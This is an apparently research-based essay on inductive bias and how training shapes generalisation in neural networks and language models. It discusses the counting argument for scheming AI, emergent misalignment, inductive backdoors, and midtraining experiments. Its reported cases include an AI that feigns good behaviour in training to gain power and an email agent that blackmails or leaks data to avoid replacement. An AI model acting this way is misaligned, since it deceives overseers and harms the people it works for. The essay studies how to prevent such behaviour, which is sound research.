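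Trained networks showed the same preference. In one experiment, each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and the training label increased with both the digit and the strength of the colour. Teney and colleagues multiplied the input of the activation function by a constant, which changes the complexity of the functions the network tends to compute. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, networks relied on the colour when the constant was small and learned the digit best when it was intermediate.

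Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for activation functions suited to particular tasks. They trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, either of which was enough to determine the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing, when only the photograph predicted the label. Networks with an activation function tuned to favour photographs relied on them more, even though the training data and the rest of the architecture were the same.

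Premise 3 needs evidence of this kind, but the researchers had tuned the activation functions on extra pictures in which only one half predicted the label, so the tuning introduced information about which half they wanted the networks to use. The effect also depended on stopping training early, because with enough further training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits.

Simplicity bias can also reduce accuracy when no misleading feature is involved. On 16 tabular datasets, such as records with dates and categories, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and tuning the activation functions closed the gap. But for image classification, a search for an activation function that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, which was already widely used. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had found suitable functions through years of trial and error, largely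 on image tasks.

The same is true of language models, at least small ones. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 models with 40 to 120 million weights for *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. Activation functions tuned to a dataset improved results on all seven datasets, but those tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code. Functions tuned to text read one character at a time did not transfer at all to text split into longer pieces, which is another sign that the encoding matters. These tests used data like the training data, so they don't show how the models would handle conflict cases.

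### The dispute over counting goals

A well-known argument about AI risk is meant to work without any knowledge of inductive bias. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether an AI system might scheme, meaning that it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument. On this argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training serves nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

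Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which holds that because a system could become a schemer in many ways, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas a network that merely memorises can do anything on new inputs. There are more functions of the second sort, so we should expect training to produce memorisers. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of numbers with up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit is

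19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost none of these functions can add. But networks trained on such sums do learn to answer new ones.

Networks can compute functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The resulting networks were less than 53% accurate on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although the bad solutions lay close by in weight space.

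The parody refutes any argument that treats all functions that fit the training data as equally likely. The uniform learner in Mingard and colleagues' experiment chose among such functions with equal probability and did no better than guessing, while actual networks did much better. But the parody doesn't show that training avoids schemers. A schemer would also do well on held-out data, so we can't tell from a network's performance on that data whether it is a schemer. Networks that do well on held-out data can still pursue a proxy after the distribution shifts, like the agents that ran past the coin.

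Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The results of applying this rule depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what procedure we use to draw it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

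A commenter on that post objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals we might choose. The post's author replied that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced such animals with legs many times. The outcome depends on the selection process, and nobody knows how hard it is to build one that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

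Bertrand's problem has a solution for a training process that we can run. The process specifies how to draw the starting weights and what to do with them, so every outcome has a definite probability, which we can estimate by running the process with many seeds. Nobody can do this yet for future systems. Defenders of the hazy argument can fairly say that we still need some opinion in the meantime, and that ignorance of inductive bias hardly justifies confidence that training will avoid schemers.

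Other defenders change what is counted. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting goals and weighing them by simplicity give the same result if we do both correctly, a point he credits partly to Evan Hubinger. He says we should count complete specifications of a system, including the parts that could be anything. A simple specification leaves more bits free, so a larger number of complete specifications contain it. Counting this way correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

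We can put the case for schemers in these terms with a little algebra. Give a system that takes L bits to specify a weight of 2^(−L). An honest system needs m bits of general machinery and h bits to specify the goal that its developers intended, so its weight is 2^(−(m + h)). A schemer needs the same machinery, c further bits for the deception, and g bits for its goal. But if any goal will do, there are 2^g such schemers, and their weights add up to

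2^g × 2^(−(m + c + g)) = 2^(−(m + c))

The length of the schemer's goal no longer affects the comparison. The ratio of the schemers' combined weight to the honest system's is 2^(h − c), where h is the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal and c is the number needed to specify deception. Schemers therefore outweigh the honest system only if h is larger than c. Byrnes thinks that a powerful system would already have the abilities that deception requires, which would make c small. He also concedes that deception takes more computation, which counts against schemers, though possibly very little.

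Belrose and Pope would reject the way this calculation divides a system into parts. They doubt that training produces networks with a separate part that could hold any goal, because it is usually more efficient to specialise the whole network for its task. They also argue that the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, but a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it is no longer supervised.

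This last argument appeals to an actual inductive bias, as it should, but *Neural Redshift* weakens it. That paper found that the tendency towards such smooth functions depends on a network's components, and that some components of a transformer strengthen it while others weaken it. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, produced fairly simple sequences, but that is far from evidence of what a capable, trained system would do. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their criticism removes one reason to expect schemers, but a figure that low needs strong evidence that training selects against them. Nobody has measured h or c in a trained network either, so the revised count doesn't yield a probability for the other side.

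### Predicting which hypothesis wins

How well researchers can predict the result of training depends on the system. For the linear model, the formula gives the result for any starting weights. For networks with seven binary inputs, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior by the probability that a function of a given accuracy would fit the training set. This predicted quite well how complex the learned functions would be across 1,000 starting points, but not which function each run would learn. When one feature is much simpler than another, larger ReLU networks will probably rely on the simpler one, such as a digit rather than a photograph.

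For agents, the guesses are less precise. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post from 2022, conjectures that training selects the simplest goal that succeeds. A simpler goal should constrain fewer weights and so occupy a larger region of weight space. In one of its examples, an agent collects apples for reward and shields to protect itself from monsters. The agent trained in short episodes where monsters were always present, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the last monster was gone. "Collect apples and shields" seems simpler than "collect apples, and shields while there are monsters". The coin agents also fit the conjecture, and perhaps the maze agents that followed colour instead of shape do too. But all these explanations came after the results, and nobody had measured the complexity of the goals.

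A commenter on the post suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how simple they are. The two ideas can lead to different predictions, because a network may learn one solution early and replace it later. Carroll and colleagues' transformers did this, and the networks trained on digits and photographs changed how much they relied on each as training went on. A prediction may therefore have to specify both the training data and when training will stop.

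Complexity is also too coarse a measure to settle many cases. Teney and colleagues found networks that computed functions of similar complexity but differed in accuracy. They list as an open problem how to predict, before training, whether an architecture suits a dataset. For a large network, the practical method is still to train it, with several seeds if the developer can afford them, and test it on conflict cases.

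## Pretraining as the source of a language model's inductive bias

Developers almost always start from a pretrained model, rather than random weights, when they teach a language model how to behave. They then post-train it, which means training it to answer questions and carry out tasks in the way they want. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used about 4 billion for the first stage of post-training.

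Starting weights are one source of inductive bias, and post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced. Different starting weights can change which feature the linear model for cows and camels uses. With s = 2 and small starting weights, it always classified by the animal. If earlier training had instead left the weight on the animal at 0 and the weight on the background at 0.5, the score for a cow on sand would be 0.6 + 0.8(0 − 2 × 0.5) = −0.2, so the same training on the same pictures would produce a model that classifies by the background.

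Pretraining also gives a language model internal features for concepts such as medicine, sarcasm or the nineteenth century. Fine-tuning can probably strengthen an existing feature more easily than it can build a new one, which would favour extensions that existing features can express. The 100 copies of BERT all started from the same pretrained weights but differed on swapped sentences, so chance also plays a part.

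### Outdated bird names

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three passes over 208 examples. In each example, the user asked for a species of bird, and the answer was a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. Afterwards the model behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states.

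The examples fit at least two hypotheses. The model could speak as if from the nineteenth century everywhere (O) or only when asked about birds (B). Betley and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. A modern assistant would almost never give only outdated names, so the examples rule out the hypothesis that nothing has changed. But the examples are equally probable under O and B, so they don't change the relative probability of the two, just as in Mingard and colleagues' calculation.

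That relative probability depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 had read many texts by nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, and none by a speaker who sounds Victorian only when naming birds, so it would devote more of its capacity to representing O. They offer this as speculation after the fact, and they have no general theory that predicts how a model will generalize from a new narrow dataset.

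### Narrow and general solutions to the same task

To support this kind of explanation, researchers need to produce the narrow solution and compare it with the general one. Soligo and colleagues (2026) did so for emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field to behave badly in many others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) discusses their work.

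Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. It still became generally misaligned when they mixed in good advice from other fields so that bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Reducing the bad advice to a twelfth of the data removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

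They obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one on questions from other fields, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller β, the general misalignment sometimes seemed to disappear, but it returned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning.

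They compared narrow and general solutions in three forms. One was a single vector added to the model's internal activations, and the others were adapters of two sizes, which are small sets of extra weights that leave the model's own weights unchanged. They made three comparisons:

- For efficiency, they rescaled each solution and measured its loss on the medical training data at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically at a smaller size.
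- For stability, they replaced each solution x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.
- They also removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and went on training it. Both the vector and the adapters went back to the general solution.

The first comparison complicates the case for inductive bias, which by definition excludes fit to the data. The general solution fitted the medical data better, which partly explains why training produced it. It isn't settled why it fitted better, but one suggestion is that a narrow model must first classify each question as medical or not, and will occasionally get this wrong. Rare mistakes can raise the average loss a lot, because the loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gives every bad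 answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. A model that gives 0.9 to 95% of them and 0.01 to the rest has a higher average probability but a loss of 0.33. However, language models recognise medical questions very easily, so it's unclear why the narrow model should make such mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules while fine-tuning on risky financial advice, looking for a less misaligned solution. None gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards. Fine-tuning the same model on different datasets gave different patterns, so the earlier training explains only part of the result.

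Researchers have also found something like the general solution inside models before any harmful fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations common to four unrelated harmful datasets. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which models acquire such features during pretraining and harmful fine-tuning amplifies them.

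These experiments start from finished chat models, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) controlled every stage by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language, where "misaligned" was a label for one of two valid ways to answer. For a hard task, more misaligned examples in pretraining made the misalignment spread more widely after narrow fine-tuning. This is more direct evidence that pretraining is responsible, though the setting was very artificial.

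### Two models and one set of cheeses

If the text a model is trained on before fine-tuning determines how it generalizes from fine-tuning, developers might be able to control that generalization by choosing the text. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a developer's description of how its models should behave. Li and colleagues added a midtraining stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss its spec.

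Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, for example for cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general preference for affordable things, a general preference for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They midtrained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

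The copies extended the preferences differently. In fields the fine-tuning had not covered, such as art, transport and fashion, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper items. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues averaged their results over four training seeds.

To check whether the documents alone had taught these values, Li and colleagues also tested models trained on the documents and on following instructions in general, but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the conversations.

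Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models with a more demanding test. Let T be the strength of a value, M the midtraining documents and C the cheese conversations. They calculated

T(M and C) − T(C only) − T(M only) + T(neither)

This is positive if the documents have more effect when the cheese conversations follow than when they don't. If the documents only taught the value directly, it would be about zero.

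| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

The asterisks mark the six results that Baines and colleagues count as clearly positive. They call Gemma's 0.043 marginal, and the other five results are compatible with zero. Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, shows the effect for pro-American values but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues used one seed per model and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so this is not an exact replication. But it suggests that much of the documents' effect in the cheese experiment came from teaching the values directly.

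The cheese experiment supports premise 3 of the argument for arbitrariness if "the data" means the fine-tuning data, which was the same for both copies. If it means all the training data, the two copies had different data, because each was also trained on documents describing the extension its developers intended. So the documents act as inductive bias in fine-tuning, but count as evidence when we consider training as a whole.

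### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent finds out from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Their spec discussed self-preservation in general terms, explaining how fear of termination can distort judgement and drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of single exchanges in ordinary conversation, with no tools or emails.

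| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of misaligned action. Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone reduced misalignment nearly as much as the two combined. With 41 million tokens of midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach the same performance. On Qwen3, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up given enough data, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero.

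The content of the spec also mattered. Some models trained on a bare list of rules reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced the rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%.

Baines and colleagues reproduced the main agentic result, finding a rate of 3% in the published Qwen2.5 model and 6% in their own training run. This evidence is considerably stronger than that from the cheeses.

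### Why OpenAI's effects faded

Tice and colleagues had already shown that pretraining text about AI can change how a model acts. They generated stories, news articles and papers in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well. When these made up about 1% of the pretraining text, the share of misaligned choices on a set of two-option questions fell from 45% to 9%. On questions that none of the documents covered, it fell from 40% to 6%. When both models were given the same post-training and prompted to behave well, the model trained on the documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model.

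OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a larger model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They midtrained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and left a third without midtraining. All three then received reasoning post-training, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks but no safety training.

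On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On most of the more realistic conversational tests, the copy trained on documents about good AI and the copy trained on documents about bad AI did about equally well, and at least as well as the copy without midtraining. On one test, the copy trained on documents about bad AI did best. On tests of agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may have made alignment more salient to the model.

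This experiment differs from Li and colleagues' in several ways, and nobody has varied them one at a time. Perhaps the most important difference is that Li and colleagues followed midtraining with fine-tuning on examples of the intended behaviour, so the documents could affect how the models extended those examples. The later training in OpenAI's experiment contained no such examples. OpenAI's experiment therefore resembles Li and colleagues' control with midtraining alone, which also did much worse than midtraining and fine-tuning together.

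The documents also differed in content. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AI systems in general, while Li and colleagues' documents explained the principles of a spec written with self-preservation in mind. Their agentic test also examined self-preservation, while OpenAI's tests covered a wider range of behaviour. On OpenAI's blackmail test, the closest to Li and colleagues', the copy trained on documents about good AI did behave better than the copy trained on documents about bad AI.

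Reinforcement learning may also weaken the effect. Baines and colleagues studied this with a fictional shipping office where a model assigns crews to voyages. They midtrained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with rules on fairness and qualifications. They then trained it on cases where the lowest-priced crew was also the right choice under the charter, and tested it on cases where it was not. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers, the documents increased the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. The inductive bias therefore also depends on how the model learns from ambiguous cases.

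But reinforcement learning doesn't always remove the effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI reduced the Anthropic model's rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described. OpenAI's training in mathematics and code did not similarly reinforce what its model had learned from documents.

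### Matched models that respond differently to the same training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that testing a model before its final stage of training can miss the influence of earlier training data. They took a model with about a billion weights, trained on 49 billion tokens, and made six copies. They trained each copy on a further 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text consisting of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

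After fine-tuning, the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. The researchers next gave them identical preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. This training aimed at helpfulness, and all the copies became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Lu and colleagues measured the erosion:

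erosion = refusal rate before preference training − refusal rate after it

| Test of harmful requests | Erosion after web text | Erosion after safety text |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

These are averages over three seeds. The safety copy had not started with a higher refusal rate, so the difference arose during the identical training. The other sources gave little or no consistent protection. When the researchers replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the safety copy's refusal rate again fell less, by 6.1 points compared with 16.9 for the web copy.

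The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same web text, but in opposite orders. On XSTest, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points, while the copy trained on it first lost 50.7.

A developer choosing between the copies by their scores before preference training would have had no reason to prefer the safety copy. The protection was rather crude, because the safety copy refused more harmless requests as well.

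The effect was smaller when the extra data was a smaller share of the earlier training data. The protection was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equaled 1% of the earlier data, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 at 0.0125%. This could help explain OpenAI's result. OpenAI does not say how much data its model had already been trained on, but if it was a trillion tokens, the midtraining added only 0.034%. Yet Li and colleagues got large effects from 41 million tokens on Qwen models already trained on many trillions, so a small share doesn't always mean a small effect. It may matter more whether the next stage of training builds on the documents.

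### The same fine-tuning at different points of one run

Lu and colleagues chose the text their copies were trained on last. In ordinary pretraining, the order of the text is random, and developers usually continue training from the final checkpoint, the last saved version of the weights. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that the choice of checkpoint can change how a model generalises.

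Researchers tested checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3, an openly published family of models. In one test, the prompt listed subtractions and additions whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The model could either do the arithmetic or continue the count. The version with 32 billion weights answered 81% of these sums correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

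The researchers then fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same examples of insecure code, a dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured how much this changed the probability of choosing misaligned answers to broad questions. The effect switched direction repeatedly during pretraining, so the same fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the internal representations connecting insecure code with bad behaviour in general can break down and recover during pretraining.

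Changes close to zero could partly be noise. Wen and colleagues averaged over four seeds, but most of their other checks for noise concern the tests that use prompts alone. Those checks are fairly convincing, since one more training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The researchers think that general and shallow solutions compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining determines which wins. These differences appear within a single pretraining run, whereas the seed studies found them between separate runs.

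Simplicity bias also did not explain which checkpoints would generalise well. Wen and colleagues measured the complexity of a model's solution in several ways, using its activations and gradients. Some measures correlated strongly with good generalisation on particular tests, but the same measure could correlate positively at one layer of the network and negatively at another. Checkpoints that generalised well could have either simple or complex solutions.

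### How far developers can engineer the bias

Midtraining experiments show that developers can influence this bias, and Wen and colleagues give some evidence that they can also do so during pretraining. They sorted OLMo's pretraining text by whether the model had moved towards arithmetic or towards counting while training on it, then trained a checkpoint further on one kind or the other. Each kind kept the model's behaviour stable in the expected direction, whereas its behaviour fluctuated when it was trained on randomly chosen text. The experiment was preliminary and targeted a single test. To do the same for a goal, developers would need a test that shows which goal a checkpoint is disposed to learn.

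Another method is meant to control which behaviors a model generalizes from fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word for a setting in which AI systems are allowed to misbehave for research purposes, and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about that setting. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a prompt that placed it in that setting. In some versions, the advice was also in a particular style, such as German or Shakespearean English. Outside the setting, the model kept the style but was less misaligned than a model without the midtraining, by about 20 percentage points on questions unlike the fine-tuning data.

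But the method did not work reliably on models of the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Prompts that merely resembled the special setting brought back some of the misbehaviour. Plainly instructing the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice worked at least as well. So developers who succeed with one model can't assume that the same method will work on a larger or smaller one.

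A few mistakes in the fine-tuning data can greatly weaken a bias that otherwise works. In the shipping office, Baines and colleagues midtrained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about the charter. When all 8,192 fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the model followed the charter in 90% of conflict cases. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the assistant chose the cheaper crew against the charter, that rate fell to 13%. Opposing examples also reduced how often a model midtrained to minimise cost chose the cheapest crew, from 92% to 46%.

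This is less surprising than it sounds, because the 164 examples contradict one of the two hypotheses, as a few pictures of cows on sand would, so inductive bias has to compete with the evidence. But real post-training data come from many sources, so they will also contain some examples that contradict what the developers intended. Li and colleagues' agentic result was somewhat more robust. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning data with examples that violated the spec, misalignment in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it.

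Midtraining also had less effect on behaviour that the later examples didn't cover. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but required only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Compliance rose less when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. The weaker effect is a serious limitation for developers who hope to instil behaviour in situations too unusual or dangerous to demonstrate. Most of these results come from a single seed.

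Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the problem. The model that had seen 164 examples of choosing the cheaper crew could still explain the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as those of the model that had seen none.

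## Training several hypotheses and choosing among them

Developers can train several hypotheses and choose among them later, whereas midtraining is meant to get a network to extend its training correctly at the first attempt. The hypotheses all fit the labelled data but give different answers on new, unlabelled inputs. In the next step, called disambiguation, developers choose one hypothesis using information that the training data lacked, such as the right answers to a few inputs on which the hypotheses disagree. Inductive bias doesn't have to single out the right hypothesis, as long as the right one is among those trained.

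For the cow and camel classifier, the labelled pictures would still show only cows on grass and camels on sand. The unlabelled pictures would include some cows on sand and camels on grass, but nobody would have to identify them.

### DivDis

Lee and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, DivDis, in 2022. A single network turns each picture into internal features, and two or more small final layers, called heads, each turn those features into a separate answer. Because the heads share the rest of the network, a training step takes only about twice as much computation as usual. Most of the extra computation comes from processing unlabelled pictures as well as labelled ones.

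Training minimises a sum of three terms:

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

- L(fᵢ) is the usual loss of head i on the labelled pictures. It keeps every head consistent with the training data.
- I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on the unlabelled pictures. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, and it is zero when the answers are independent.
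- The last term compares how often a head gives each answer on the unlabelled pictures with an expected frequency p(y), such as half "cow" and half "camel". It discourages a head from fitting the labelled pictures and then answering "cow" to everything else.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

DivDis penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions instead of rewarding the heads for disagreeing. Lee and colleagues point out that a head rewarded for disagreeing could give the exact opposite of another head's answer on every unlabelled picture while using the same feature, such as the background. Mutual information is as high for exact opposites as for exact copies, so DivDis penalises both.

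Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. Knowing the animal then tells us nothing about the background, so the animal function and the background function have a mutual information of zero. Every other pair of the four functions that fit the cow and camel pictures has a mutual information of at least 0.08. DivDis with two heads therefore does best if one head learns the animal and the other learns the background.

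### Choosing a head

To choose between the heads, Lee and colleagues ask a person to label the few unlabelled pictures on which the heads' predictions differ most. They then keep the head that gets the most of these pictures right.

Labelling pictures at random also works but takes more labels. Lee and colleagues prove that m random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ if

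m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. Suppose one of two heads is always right and the other is wrong on every conflict case. If half the pictures are conflict cases, Δ is 0.5 and about 35 labels give 95% confidence. If a tenth are, Δ is 0.1 and the bound rises to about 880. But a single label is enough if it is for a picture on which the heads disagree. In an experiment with pictures that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label for a disputed picture was indeed enough, while random labelling took up to 32.

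A person may be able to choose a head without labeling anything. Lee and colleagues also used a technique that highlights the part of a picture each head relies on. For a picture from the original training data, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew that the labels referred to vehicles could have chosen the right head from that picture alone, even though both heads gave the same answer.

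Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, give another example of how little data a person may need to check. They recreated an old and probably untrue story about a network that was supposed to detect tanks in forests but had learned to detect the weather. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it relied on brightness. Their algorithm then found another hypothesis that fitted the same pictures. The two unlabelled pictures on which the hypotheses disagreed most were enough to show which of them detected tanks.

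Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with every labelled waterbird on water and every labelled landbird on land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each network did worst. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, far below guessing, while DivDis scored 82.4% with 16 labels. Training two networks independently and choosing between them in the same way scored only 36.0%. Retraining with another seed did not produce a good alternative because both networks had the same bias towards the background.

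The improvement was much smaller on real chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest, so a network can detect the drain rather than the disease. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the probability of scoring a diseased patient above a healthy one from 0.72 to 0.74.

### The cost of rare conflict cases

The bird experiment suited DivDis because conflict cases were common in the unlabelled pictures. The share of inputs on which the concepts disagree is the mix rate. To see its effect, take two heads that each answer "cow" half the time and disagree on a share r of the unlabelled pictures, equally often in each direction. Their mutual information, in natural units (nats), is

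I(r) = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

This is ln 2, or 0.69, if the heads are identical (r = 0) or exactly opposite (r = 1). It is 0.37 if they disagree on 10% of the pictures and zero if they disagree on half.

Suppose that only 10% of the unlabelled pictures are conflict cases. If one head classifies by the animal and another by the background, they will disagree on that 10%, and DivDis will penalise them for agreeing on the rest. They could reduce the penalty by also disagreeing about pictures of cows on grass, if anything distinguishes the unlabelled pictures from the labelled ones. The penalty is substantial, since Lee and colleagues usually gave it ten times the weight of the training loss.

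Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, independently developed a similar method, D-BAT, with a different measure of diversity. They train one model in the ordinary way, then train another to fit the labelled data and disagree with it as much as possible on the unlabelled data. If pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives to answer y, the penalty on each unlabelled input is

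−log [p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow)]

This is near zero if the models confidently disagree. If both give "cow" a probability of 0.99, it is about 3.9.

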